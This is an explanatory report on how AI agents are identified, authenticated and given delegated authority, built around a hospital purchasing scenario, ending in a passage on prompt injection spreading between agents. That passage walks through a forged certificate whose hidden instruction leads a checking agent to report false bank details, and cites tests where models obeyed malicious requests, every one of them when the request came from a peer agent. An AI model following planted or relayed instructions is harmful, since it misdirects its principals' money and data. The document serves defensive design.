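Engineers have long authenticated people by checking something they know, have or are, such as a password, a phone or a fingerprint. Each of these leads back to one body that stays the same from day to day. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) explains that an agent has nothing comparable. Anyone who copies an agent's files, including its secret keys, can run a second agent that nobody can distinguish from the first. Some agents exist for only a few seconds. An agent can also act differently when given the same request again,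 so colleagues can't reliably recognise it by its behaviour. Its owner can change its model, instructions or server overnight and keep the name.

Many organisations give their agents no identity of their own. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and only 21.9% treated agents as separate parties. If all the supplier's agents use one key, nobody can tell from the log which of them moved the delivery date. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US standards agency NIST, describes another common shortcut, in which people give an agent their own login, so the log records the agent's actions as the person's.

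### The layers of an agent's identity

"Who is this?" can have at least five different answers when the sender is an agent, and the hospital needs different ones for different decisions:

| Layer | For the contractor's agent | A decision that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained network it runs on | Whether a second checker is likely to miss the same forgeries |
| Instructions and memory | The contractor's prompt, the tools it can use and the notes it has kept | Whether "checked" means that it reads every page |
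| Running instance | The copy at work on a particular server this morning | Which copy to stop if one starts approving everything |
| Operator | The company that runs it and keeps its keys, either the contractor or a firm it pays | Whom to call after a break-in |
| Principal | The contractor, for whom it acts | Whether its finding counts under the purchase contract |

Before releasing the payment, the hospital has to know that the finding comes from an agent acting for the contractor. The model's name wouldn't establish this, because thousands of other agents run on the same model. The hospital does need to know the model if it wants a second checker that doesn't share the first one's blind spots, and the contractor's name is of little use for that.

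### Checking one message

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol that Google introduced for agents of different organisations to find each other and exchange tasks. Suppose the contractor's agent uses it to report that the safety certificate is in order. A careful check has five steps:

1. The contractor publishes an agent card, a small file at a standard location on its website. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, the card must include the agent's name, version and skills and the address for messages. A signature is optional.
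2. The hospital's agent downloads the card over an encrypted connection. The contractor's web server presents a certificate, in which an organisation that browsers trust confirms that the server's key belongs to that domain name.
3. The hospital's software checks the card's signature. The contractor made it with a private key that only the contractor should have, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The software first puts the card's contents into a standard order, so that the same contents always produce the same string of characters.
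4. The contractor's agent sends its report along with a new signature, s = Sign(private key, m), where m contains details of this particular message.
5. The hospital's software computes Verify(public key, m, s). It also confirms that the message is recent, that nobody has sent it before and that the contractor hasn't withdrawn the key.

A2A leaves the method for step 4 to other standards. In one draft standard that Otsuka and colleagues describe, m includes the type of request, its address, the time and a number the sender uses only once. It should also include a fingerprint of the text, because otherwise a system relaying the message could change "rejected" to "approved". Many agents instead send a bearer token, which anyone who steals it can use. Someone who steals a signed message can't send a different one without the private key.

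The weakest point is usually the source of the public key. The signature on a card can include an address for downloading the key. An impostor could register a similar domain, copy the contractor's card, sign it with their own key and give the address of that key. The signature would be valid, so the hospital needs to get the contractor's domain or key from a source it already trusts, such as the signed contract. A2A has no standard registry where the hospital could look these up. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) likewise explains that a signature protects the contents of a card, but the reader has to decide separately whether to work with the organisation behind the key.

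In practice, many systems do far less. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, cites a 2025 scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers that gave agents access to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Authentication is a burden mainly because people must issue keys, replace them before they expire and decide whom to trust. It needs little computing time. When Prakash added signed identities to a working group of agents, they took 2.35 milliseconds, less than a thousandth of the total running time.

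If all five steps succeed, the hospital knows that somebody with the contractor's private key recently sent this exact message. It doesn't know whether the certificate is valid, whether the agent opened the file or whether the contractor is honest. Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, point out that an agent can produce a valid signature while acting outside its purpose. A signature also doesn't reveal prompt injection, and it may make a manipulated agent's false report more convincing. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares identifying an agent to knowing who is at the door, which isn't enough to decide whether to open it.

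Authentication still makes it harder for the contractor to deny sending the message, and it lets the hospital connect the message to the agent's record. Without it, the hospital couldn't be sure that the reliability scores in its files belong to the agent that sent the message.

In a shared channel, the company that runs the platform could do much of the work of identifying agents. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Campbell, 2026), a draft with co-authors from Anthropic and OpenAI, proposes that the platform sign a statement that names one agent. Once another company's service has agreed to trust the platform, it can recognise each of the platform's agents without registering them individually. The platform never reassigns an agent's identifier, because a new agent could otherwise inherit a retired agent's access.

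### Proving which model is running

A valid key doesn't show what software produced the message. The contractor may have promised a particular model and then switched to a cheaper one. Developers publish model cards for their models, but a card doesn't prove that a given service is using the model it describes.

Attestation provides technical evidence of what is running. One form checks a program before giving it a credential. SPIRE, a widely used tool for this, checks properties such as the user account a program runs under and the fingerprint of its software package. A rogue program on the contractor's server therefore can't get the checking agent's credential just by requesting it.

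A stronger form relies on hardware. Some processors can compute a hash of the software they load, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software. The processor signs the hash with a key that its manufacturer built in, and the hospital compares the hash with that of the approved version. The hash can also cover the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and the model's maker can publish that hash without revealing the weights. Nvidia's Open Agent Safety Platform offers hardware monitoring as an option (Jadhav, 2026, *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents*).

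The hospital would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer. If the contractor rents its model from an AI company, only that company can attest to the weights. The hash of an agent's software and weights doesn't change when the agent reads a malicious document, so a manipulated agent would still pass the test.

When attestation isn't available, the hospital can look for a substituted model by asking the same question many times. Suppose the promised model calls a certain borderline certificate valid 70% of the time, and a cheaper model does so 50% of the time. A single answer reveals almost nothing. To distinguish the two with a 5% chance of error in either direction, the hospital needs about

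n = [1.645 × (√(0.7 × 0.3) + √(0.5 × 0.5)) / (0.7 − 0.5)]² ≈ 62

independent answers. So behaviour can help to identify a model, even though it can't identify the sender of one message.

Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin used a more general test of this kind in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They tested 31 services that offered Meta's openly available Llama models, and 11 gave answers measurably different from those of the original weights. These differences don't prove fraud, since a provider may compress a model to save memory or use different settings. The method needs a trustworthy sample of the original model's answers. A dishonest provider could recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, so the hospital should mix them in with ordinary work.

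### When an updated agent is still the same agent

Otsuka and colleagues describe a proposal to put the hash of an agent's model and software version in its identity document, so that changing either invalidates the identity. The hospital would then notice if the contractor's agent switched to a new model, but even a small security fix would invalidate the agent's identity. Staff who have to approve the agent again every week will soon do so without checking it.

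The opposite approach is to keep the same identity through every change, as people usually keep their names. This is convenient, but the hospital might then credit a model installed yesterday with two years of good results.

Blackburn and colleagues propose a registration record with a version history. The record lists the organisation, the person or role responsible, the software, the tools the agent may use and its current key. The agent keeps its name when these details change, and others can see what has changed. This seems the most sensible arrangement, because different changes matter for different decisions. A new model is a reason to retest how well the agent reads certificates, but it doesn't affect the contract. Moving the agent to another server matters for security but hardly at all for accuracy. If the supplier bought the contractor's business, the agent might keep its model,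 instructions, memory and even its keys, yet the hospital would no longer have an independent checker.

If the contractor starts a second copy of its agent, the agent's name applies equally to both. After a week the copies have different memories, and only one of them may know that the hospital agreed to accept a late certificate. Each copy therefore needs its own identifier under the shared name. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (the NCCoE), asked whether the information that identifies an agent should be fixed or last only for a task. The hospital probably needs both a lasting name for the agent and a temporary identifier for each copy.

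### Checking that an instruction comes from the right person

Agents also need to authenticate people. When the buyer posts "pay the supplier today", the hospital's agent should check which account sent the message, because anyone can copy the buyer's display name and picture. Checking the account is enough for a routine question but not for a large payment, since somebody may have stolen the buyer's password or sat down at their unlocked computer.

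For such cases, the agent can ask for confirmation by another route. Otsuka and colleagues describe a standard called CIBA, in which the agent sends its request to the hospital's login system. The system shows the request on a phone the buyer registered earlier, and the agent gets permission to continue only if the buyer approves. The buyer doesn't need to be logged in to the channel at the time, so this suits an agent that has been working on a task since the day before.

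The approval should apply to one exact payment. Blackburn and colleagues do this with a hash of the payment's details, roughly

d = H(payer, payee, account number, amount, currency, fees, time limit, one-time number).

If somebody changes the account number after the buyer has approved the payment, the hash changes and no longer matches the approval. The method can't detect an account number that was already wrong when the buyer saw it, so the phone has to display the details clearly and the buyer has to read them.

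People stop reading approval requests that come too often. NIST compares this to attacks in which criminals send login requests to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. An agent that asks the buyer to approve every reminder email would train the buyer to approve the fraudulent payment too. The hospital should require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse.

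A message relayed by another agent needs more care. If the supplier's agent writes that the head of radiology has agreed to Friday, the hospital's agent has authenticated only the supplier's agent. It still needs the approval directly from the head of radiology, or in a message signed by the head of radiology.

### Telling people that a teammate is an AI

People in the channel need to know which of their teammates are AI systems. In the advertising experiment by Ju and Aral, nearly everyone with an AI partner guessed that it was an AI, but they had worked with it closely. An electrician who receives one text message about Thursday has much less evidence for judging whether the sender is an AI.

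Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires providers (the companies that put AI systems on the market) to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI. Providers must make this clear no later than the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The article separately requires machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

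An "AI" label beside an agent's name in the channel would probably meet the first duty for the people who see it. The electrician doesn't see the label, so the agent should say in the text message itself that an AI system wrote it. The case is less clear when an agent drafts a message and the buyer sends it under their own name, because the buyer is then arguably the one talking to the electrician.

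The duty requires disclosing only that a message comes from an AI system, so the electrician may still not know which company runs the system or whose interests it serves. "I'm the hospital's AI scheduling assistant" is more useful than "I'm an AI". Disclosure rules also do little against impostors, since someone who uses an AI system to pose as the buyer will leave out the label.

### Proving that someone is a person

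Proof of personhood lets people show that they aren't AI systems. *Personhood Credentials* (2024), by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues, describes a digital credential with two essential properties. An issuer gives each person at most one, and people can use it without revealing who they are.

The issuer first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential. A government office could do this with a passport. The company behind World ID does it with a scan of the iris. The person's phone then stores a secret. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that shows the phone has a valid credential without revealing which one. It can also compute a pseudonym for that website, such as

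pseudonym = F(secret, website),

where F is a function that nobody can reverse. The same person always gets the same pseudonym on one website, so they can't open a thousand accounts there. Two websites see unrelated pseudonyms and can't connect them.

This would help the hospital if it asked the public to comment online on moving its scanning department, because one company with a thousand agents could otherwise drown out the patients. It would add little in the purchasing channel, where the agent has to verify that a message comes from the buyer in particular. The credential also doesn't prove that a person is typing, because its owner can sell it or let an agent use their phone. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is looking at credentials that link agents to a user's identity, but according to NIST this work is at an early stage.

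### Privacy, exclusion and control

Identifying an agent often means identifying the person behind it. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks why anyone wants to identify agents and how identification affects the people the agents act for. If a personal agent shows the same identifier to a pharmacy, a bank and a job website, the three can combine what they know about its owner.

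Engineers can reduce this problem by giving the agent a different identifier for each service, or by letting it reveal only the facts that a service needs. *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), a draft that has since expired, applied the second idea to agent cards. A pharmacy might learn that the agent acts for an adult with a valid prescription, without learning which other services the agent has used. But somebody has to be able to find the owner if the agent commits fraud. As a compromise, an independent body could keep a record linking the agent to its owner and disclose it only under a court order, though thieves and governments may want that database.

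Identity checks can also exclude people. Someone may have no passport or smartphone, or an eye condition that makes an iris scan fail. Small firms may struggle with the paperwork for a certified agent. Otsuka and colleagues mention the risk of a two-tier web in connection with the OpenID Foundation's work on agents. Supporters of personhood credentials reply that several issuers could offer different ways to qualify, including in person. That would help, but each additional issuer gives some people a chance to obtain a second credential, which weakens the limit of one per person. A service can avoid part of this dilemma by not asking for proof when little is at stake, such as when a courier's agent wants a loading bay's opening hours.

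The third worry is that a few large companies would decide who counts as a legitimate agent. If every service relies on the platform to identify agents, the platform can shut a small firm's agent out of all of them by suspending one account, and it may also see which services each agent visits. Decentralised identifiers, which their owners create and control themselves, are meant to prevent this. Prakash argues that they only move the problem, since anyone can create one and others still need a reason to trust it. The contractor could instead use keys published under its own domain name. It would then depend on the companies that run the domain name system, but not on a competitor in the AI agent market. For two firms that already have a contract, this seems the better choice.

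### Standards in late 2026

NIST has not yet produced an identity standard for agents. Its February concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises submissions to a separate NIST inquiry. Respondents who wrote about identity wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, and agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are a good but incomplete basis for agents. NCCoE is still inviting comments on its project web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and treats a practical demonstration as one of several options. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is now the US government's term for AI.) In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from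 misuse, which are relevant to agents as well as people.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is discussing several drafts. The broadest, AIMS, combines existing standards into a system for identifying and authorising agents. In April it was still a proposal by individuals, and its security section read "TODO Security". Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* that it has since moved into the IETF's working group on the identity of running software. Flanagan also describes two independent proposals for authorising agents that are both called AAuth. One is now being discussed at the OpenID Foundation, and the other would extend OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your calendar" requests. The IETF's OAuth group spent part of the autumn examining whether its old assumptions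 still hold when software acts with less human involvement. Flanagan (2026) stresses in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that discussing a proposal there doesn't make it a standard.

The hospital doesn't have to wait for these groups to finish. Web certificates, OAuth and signed agent cards are available now, and the payments company Block already runs a combination of OAuth and workload credentials in production. Firms still lack a common way to interpret each other's claims about their agents. Until they have one, the hospital and the contractor will have to put the details in their contract, including the agent's domain, how the contractor will announce a new key or model, and whom to phone if a key leaks.

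## Passing authority from people to agents and limiting it

After the hospital identifies an agent, it still has to decide what the agent may do. This step is called authorization. People usually authorize agents through delegation, which means passing on some of their own authority so that the agent can act for them. The simplest way is to give the agent a login, but this gives it far more power than most tasks need.

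### Borrowed logins and pooled rights

The buyer's login may give access to their email, every supplier's prices and payments of up to €200,000, while the agent needs access only to the scanner order. If the agent misunderstands a request or an attacker manipulates it, the harm can extend to everything the buyer can access.

Keeping keys away from an agent only partly protects against misuse. Anthropic's *How agent identity works* explains that Claude Tag stores its keys separately from the agent. A proxy, a program between the agent and the outside network, adds the right key to each permitted request. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the key but can still make any request the proxy allows.

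An agent in a shared channel can't safely have the combined rights of all its users. Suppose the buyer may read contracts, the head of radiology may read patient records, and a porter may read neither. An agent with their combined rights could show patient records to the porter. If it had only the rights that all three share, it could read neither the contracts nor the records.

An agent that gives the porter those records is a confused deputy, meaning that someone without the authority to do something has induced a party with that authority to do it for them. Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988 with the story of a compiler that could write to a protected folder, where it kept statistics. A user asked it to save some output under the name of the billing file in that folder, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The compiler had permission to change that file and the user did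 not, but nothing made the compiler check whose permission it was using.

Because Anthropic gives Claude its own permissions in each Slack channel, a member can have Claude read a repository they can't open themselves. This is reasonable if an administrator chose the permissions with every member in mind. Otherwise, any member can turn Claude into a confused deputy, a program that misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), by the security company Tenable, quotes a warning from Anthropic's documentation that access attached to a public channel extends to anyone who joins it. It adds that connections to services such as Google Drive reuse the login of the administrator who set them up.

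Anthropic plans an optional check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's permissions and the requester's own permissions allow it. The porter could then no longer ask for patient records, but could still read an answer that the head of radiology had requested in the same channel.

### One chain of delegation

Suppose that at 9:00 on Tuesday the buyer gives the hospital's agent permission for one day to read contracts and spend up to €50,000. At 14:00 this agent asks the contractor's checking agent to compare a certificate with contract 17, and gives it read access to that contract for an hour.

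| | May read | May spend | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's own rights | All purchasing files | €200,000 | While in the job |
| Grant to the hospital's agent | All contracts | €50,000 | Tuesday 9:00 to Wednesday 9:00 |
| Grant to the checking agent | Contract 17 | Nothing | Tuesday 14:00 to 15:00 |

The checking agent's effective authority is the intersection of everything along the chain:

A = R ∩ G₁ ∩ G₂,

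where R stands for the buyer's own rights, G₁ for the grant to the hospital's agent and G₂ for the grant to the checking agent. For money this means the lowest limit, and for time the period that all the grants cover. At 14:30 the checking agent can therefore read contract 17 but not contract 18, and it can't spend anything. If the hospital's agent had tried to pass on a budget of €80,000, no more than €50,000 of it could have been valid. If it had granted an hour's access at 8:30 on Wednesday, the access would have ended at 9:00.

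In the Agent Identity Protocol, which Prakash designed, one token can carry both grants. The buyer's system signs a block of data that contains its identity, the permitted actions, a spending ceiling, an expiry time and a limit on how often agents may delegate further. The hospital's agent then adds and signs its own block, which names the checking agent, the narrower rights and the purpose. When the checking agent presents this token and asks for contract 17, the hospital's file server has to:

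1. Look up the public keys and check every signature.
2. Confirm that no block grants more than the one before it.
3. Confirm that the grants cover reading contract 17.
4. Check the expiry time, the number of delegations and that each delegation states a purpose.

The server should also make the sender prove that it is the checking agent, since a thief could otherwise use a stolen token. And it needs to look up the buyer's own rights, which may have changed since the buyer's system signed the token. If the hospital cut the buyer's spending limit to €20,000 at noon, the token would still contain the figure of €50,000.

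Money needs extra care because the protocol's budget sets a ceiling for each token but doesn't track total spending. The hospital's agent could make two payments of €30,000, and neither would exceed €50,000. Prakash leaves tracking the total to the software that runs the agents. Blackburn and colleagues point out that even a system that tracks the total can fail when two requests arrive together. It may check both against a remaining budget of €50,000 and approve both, for a total of €60,000. Reserving €30,000 before approving the first payment prevents this, because only €20,000 is then left for the second.

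### Designs for limiting what an agent can do

With OAuth, the buyer logs in to an authorization server and approves a list of permissions, and the server issues a token that contains them. The agent then sends this token to the service it needs to use. MCP, which connects agents to tools, uses a version of OAuth for protected servers.

This works well for one agent and one service but less well for chains. The hospital's agent can't itself narrow its token for the checking agent and has to ask the authorization server for a new one. If the contractor's services have their own authorization server, the two organisations must first agree to accept each other's tokens. Prakash also objects that the new token doesn't record the chain behind it, though the token exchange standard has an optional field for earlier actors.

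Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder add limits without asking anyone. They use a keyed hash H, a calculation that is easy to perform but practically impossible to reverse:

s₀ = H(k, "read contracts")
s₁ = H(s₀, "only contract 17")
s₂ = H(s₁, "until 15:00")

Here k is a secret that the file server holds. The hospital's agent receives s₀, computes s₁ and s₂, and passes on only s₂ and the text of the limits. The checking agent can use s₂ to add another limit, but it can't recover s₁ to remove the deadline. The server checks the result by recomputing the chain from k.

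Every service that checks macaroons needs k, and anyone with k can forge them. Biscuit, a later format, avoids this weakness by using public-key signatures. The Agent Identity Protocol builds on Biscuit and adds ways to look up agents' keys and to carry tokens over MCP and A2A.

In Prakash's security test, the protocol rejected all 600 attempts, but these covered only six kinds of attack, each repeated 100 times. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of the six kinds, including attempts to use a tool outside the granted scope. Unsurprisingly, they missed excessive delegation and delegation without a stated purpose, because the rules against these belong to the new protocol. None of the attacks involved an agent doing harm within its granted rights, a problem Prakash considers outside the token's purpose.

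Users may also want to control which agents can contact theirs. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a central service, the Provider, where users set a policy for this. If the hospital's policy accepts the checking agent, the Provider gives that agent a one-time key. The checking agent uses the key to obtain a token from the hospital's agent. Only the checking agent can use this token, which expires after a set time or number of requests.

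Syros and colleagues tested eight attacks. SAGA blocked seven, including an attempt to use another agent's token. In the eighth, a malicious agent held a valid token and could keep sending requests until the token ran out. SAGA also doesn't limit which contracts the hospital's agent may open after it accepts a request, so the hospital would need other controls for that. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) explains that the Provider both runs the registry and enforces contact policies, so a dishonest Provider could let in agents that users had blocked.

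Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, rely more on a live graph of relationships than on the contents of a token. An agent may view a file only if a person with the right to view it has delegated to the agent, directly or through other agents. The agent must also have an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to. Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules never give an agent access unless all of these conditions are met.

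Checks against the graph also reflect changes that a token would not. If the buyer loses access to contracts at noon, the next check fails for every agent that depended on the buyer. But every request has to go through a central engine, which is easier to arrange within the hospital than across several companies. Narrowing an agent's access also takes some planning. In the basic model, an agent with the buyer's delegation can read whatever the buyer can read in its part of the organisation, so the hospital would have to separate contract 17 from the rest to share only that contract.

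### Withdrawing authority

Suppose the buyer cancels the hospital agent's grant at 14:20. The checking agent's access depended on that grant and should end too, but the file server will treat its token as valid until 15:00 unless the server receives notice of the cancellation. The Agent Identity Protocol mainly relies on tokens that last less than an hour. An agent can do much more than a person in that time. At ten requests per second, it could make 24,000 requests in the remaining 40 minutes.

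*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) describes work by Parakhin that limits the number of actions instead, so that a faster agent can't do more damage before it needs new permission. SAGA's tokens have such a limit. If each token covers 20 requests, an agent can make at most 20 more after the cancellation. But it must contact the Provider five times to make 100 requests, compared with once if a token covered all of them.

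Agents with more than one source of authority complicate matters. Say the finance office has separately given the checking agent access to contract 17. Its total authority is then the union of what the two chains allow, and it should keep its access when the buyer's chain ends. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat delegations as arrows in a graph G that starts from trusted sources. If reach(G) is the set of agents that some unbroken chain of arrows connects to a trusted source, cancelling delegation e should remove

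T = reach(G) \ reach(G without e).

T is the set of agents that had authority before the cancellation and have no remaining chain after it. Here T doesn't include the checking agent, because finance's chain remains. A simpler system that revokes the agent at the end of the cancelled arrow and everyone below it would wrongly cut off the checking agent and any helper it uses. If the buyer had been the checking agent's only source of authority, both the agent and its helper should lose access. A system that checks only the hospital's own agents would then miss a helper run by another company.

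Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 cancellations of delegated authority on records of agents working in test programs. Revoking the authority of everyone below the cancelled delegation gave the right result in 35.7% of cases, and limiting revocation to one organisation gave it in 49.0%. Their own method was always right, but this follows from how they define the right result.

Cancelling two delegations at once can go wrong even with this formula. If the buyer and finance both withdraw and the software processes each cancellation separately, the checking agent keeps its access because its other chain is still intact each time. The software has to remove both delegations before it computes who still has access. In about 21% of nearly 40,000 simulated cases, processing the cancellations separately left at least one agent with access it should have lost.

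The right response also depends on the reason for the cancellation. If the buyer no longer needs the check, finance's grant should stay in place. But if an attacker controls the checking agent, the hospital has to block the agent itself, whoever authorised it.

All these checks are quick compared with the seconds that a language model takes to work on a task:

| Design | Measured time | Conditions |
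|---|---|---|
| Agent Identity Protocol | About 0.2 milliseconds added per tool call | Both programs on one machine |
| SAGA | 0.165 seconds added per task | Tasks of 28 to 365 seconds, agents and Provider on three continents |
| Relational authorization | Median check of 6.8 milliseconds, up from 5.3 | About 786,000 relationships |
| VERA | 46 to 464 milliseconds to verify a revocation | Graphs of 200 to 2,000 agents |

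The average time for relational authorization more than doubled, so some checks were slow, which the median doesn't reflect. VERA's figure applies only when notice of a revocation arrives, and the system doesn't deliver that notice itself.

Revoking access also doesn't erase what an agent has already read. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that stored results can outlast the right to see their source, and that a queued message may go out after someone has withdrawn approval for it. Pluto Security reports that any member of a Claude Tag channel can set up a recurring task, which keeps running after its creator has left the organisation. So when the buyer changes jobs, the hospital has to review scheduled tasks, queued payments and saved files as well as tokens.

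### What permissions miss

An agent can combine permitted facts into something its user shouldn't know. Suppose the contractor may see that the hospital ordered two scanners and that the total scanner budget is €1.8 million. The contractor's agent can work out a price of about €900,000 each, which the supplier and the hospital have agreed to keep confidential. Tallam cites an attack that split a legitimate request into parts that were each harmless but together broke the security policy. The attack had a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios.

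Some systems label data to restrict who may receive it, a method Zhou and Zhang discuss under information-flow control. A summary of two documents then carries the restrictions of both. This would stop the agent from sending a mixture of contract terms and patient data to somebody who is allowed to see only the contracts. It wouldn't protect the scanner price, because the contractor is allowed to see both sources. Somebody has to notice that the combination is sensitive and write a rule for it.

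Permissions also don't ensure that an agent sticks to its purpose. If the delivery is late, the hospital's agent might rent a mobile scanner for €45,000. The payment is under the limit, so it passes every check, but the buyer wanted the agent to arrange an installation. The Agent Identity Protocol requires each delegation to state a purpose, but the receiving service checks only that the field isn't empty.

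Tallam describes a system that goes further by working out from the task description which tool calls to expect. It completed all the harmless tasks in its tests and raised a warning for every injected attack. Zhou and Zhang observe that people usually specify a goal and the agent chooses the steps as it learns more, which makes real tasks harder to predict. Renting a scanner might even be a good idea. The buyer can restrict the agent's spending by dividing the budget, for example into €8,000 for the crew and transport and €42,000 that only the supplier's account can receive. The agent would then have to ask before renting anything.

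### Answers that a whole channel can read

In a shared channel, the right to read a document and the right to post its contents are different things. If an answer draws on documents D₁ to Dₙ, posting it respects everyone's permissions only when

M ⊆ R(D₁) ∩ … ∩ R(Dₙ),

where M is the set of people who can read the channel and R(D) the set who may read document D. A check on the person asking is not enough. The buyer may have every right to see the hospital's internal floor plans, but the supplier's staff in the same channel may not.

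According to Anthropic, a member of a Claude Tag channel can let Claude use their personal connections for a request, but colleagues' requests can't use them. The member can review every result before Claude posts it, or only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive, such as salaries or medical information. The check doesn't consider whether others in the channel have the same access, so a floor plan might be posted without review in a channel that includes a supplier who couldn't otherwise see it. On Anthropic's Enterprise plan, an administrator can require members to review every result obtained through their connections.

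The audience can also grow after the answer appears, because new members of a channel can read earlier messages, as Tenable notes. For restricted documents, the agent could instead post a link and let the file server check each reader's access. This is less convenient, but it keeps working when somebody joins the channel or loses access to the document.

### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

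Evidence from programmers suggests that if the hospital asked the buyer to approve everything the agent does, the buyer would soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. That rate by itself is weak evidence that users have stopped reading, since most requests are probably harmless.

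Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%). The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks each action instead of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring both checks would have stopped only six more, for a total of 943.

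The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people may do better when their own files are at risk. Anthropic also sells the product it was testing. The classifier may be much worse at judging whether the user authorised an action than at judging whether the action is obviously destructive. Tallam, writing before Anthropic published these results, cites an evaluation of Claude Code's permission system that found a miss rate of 81% in deliberately ambiguous scenarios.

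People seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents and only 3% of its individual requests. The difference suggests that a buyer would review one installation plan more carefully than 200 separate actions, although people may reject more plans because plans contain more to disagree with.

Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention at the time, but somebody has to set and maintain them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which isolates an agent's tools, as safe but demanding to maintain, because each new capability needs configuring. People also tend to set limits that are too loose. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules in effect allowed almost any command.

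The hospital could combine the two methods. The buyer would approve the installation plan once, including its budget and the accounts that may receive money. The agent could then pay up to €5,000 at a time to those accounts, but would need approval for a larger sum, a new recipient or a changed account number. If three of its 40 payments that week need approval, the buyer has time to read all three properly. The payment system should enforce these limits, because an agent manipulated by an attacker may ignore limits that exist only in its instructions.

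## Attacks that spread through a team, and how they are contained

A spending limit caps how much one manipulated agent can pay out, but it doesn't stop that agent from misleading its teammates, which have their own budgets and access.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. *What Guides the Agent* (2026) writes an agent's choice of action as

y = F(q, C),

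where q is the user's request and C is everything else in front of the model, such as web pages, files and the results of tools. Both go into the same function, and nothing reliably marks q as the only part with authority. The paper calls such an agent "honest but vulnerable". It doesn't set out to work against its user, but it can mistake planted text in C for an instruction.

In a team, C also includes what colleagues write. The buyer's agent reads reports from the contractor's agent, which has read certificates, emails and web pages that nobody at the hospital has seen. A stranger with no access to the hospital's channel can therefore still get text to the buyer's agent through the contractor's agent. *What Guides the Agent* treats users as trusted and outside sources as untrusted. This is reasonable for a personal assistant, but a teammate fits neither category. The contractor's agent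 works under a contract and has a valid signature and a good record, but its next message may still repeat a stranger's words.

Messages from colleagues tend to get less scrutiny. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes teams in which helper agents carry out work assigned by a lead agent without checking it independently. An attacker who compromises a low-ranking helper can use its position to send instructions to the lead or to other helpers.

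### One attack, step by step

Suppose a forger wants the hospital's payment for the scanners to go to the forger's own bank account. The forger never contacts the hospital:

| Step | What happens | What could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A forged certificate containing a hidden instruction reaches the contractor | Getting certificates directly from the body that issues them |
| 2 | The checking agent follows the hidden text. It reports that the certificate is valid and adds that the supplier has new bank details | Letting a model without tools read the file and fill in a fixed form (number, issuer, date) |
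| 3 | The buyer's agent checks the signature on the report, which is genuine, and believes all of it | A rule that the contractor's reports are evidence about certificates and nothing else |
| 4 | The buyer's agent pays the new account | A payment system that accepts only accounts a person has confirmed by another route |
| 5 | The buyer's agent saves the account number in its notes and passes it to the finance office's agent | A record of where each note came from, so that staff can find and delete every copy |

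Zhou and Zhang distinguish between informing a decision and authorising it, and that distinction fails at step 3. A certificate may supply a fact, and a directory the hospital trusts may supply evidence of which account belongs to the supplier, but neither can authorise a payment.

The contractor has to install the second safeguard, and the hospital can't easily see whether it is running. A dishonest contractor won't run it at all. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that an agent's owner can switch off any guard that the owner operates. The hospital should therefore choose its own safeguards as if the checking agent were hostile, even while it keeps using the agent's reports.

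### How often agents obey a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, tested whether agents respond differently to a harmful request depending on its source. They built three small applications around each of 18 models and tried to get the agents to install malware on the computers they were using. In the first application, the request came from the user. In the second, the user asked an ordinary question, and the request was in a document that the agent retrieved to answer the question. In the third, one agent retrieved the document and passed the request to a second agent, which could carry it out.

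| Source of the request | Models that complied |
|---|---|
| A malicious user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| A poisoned document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

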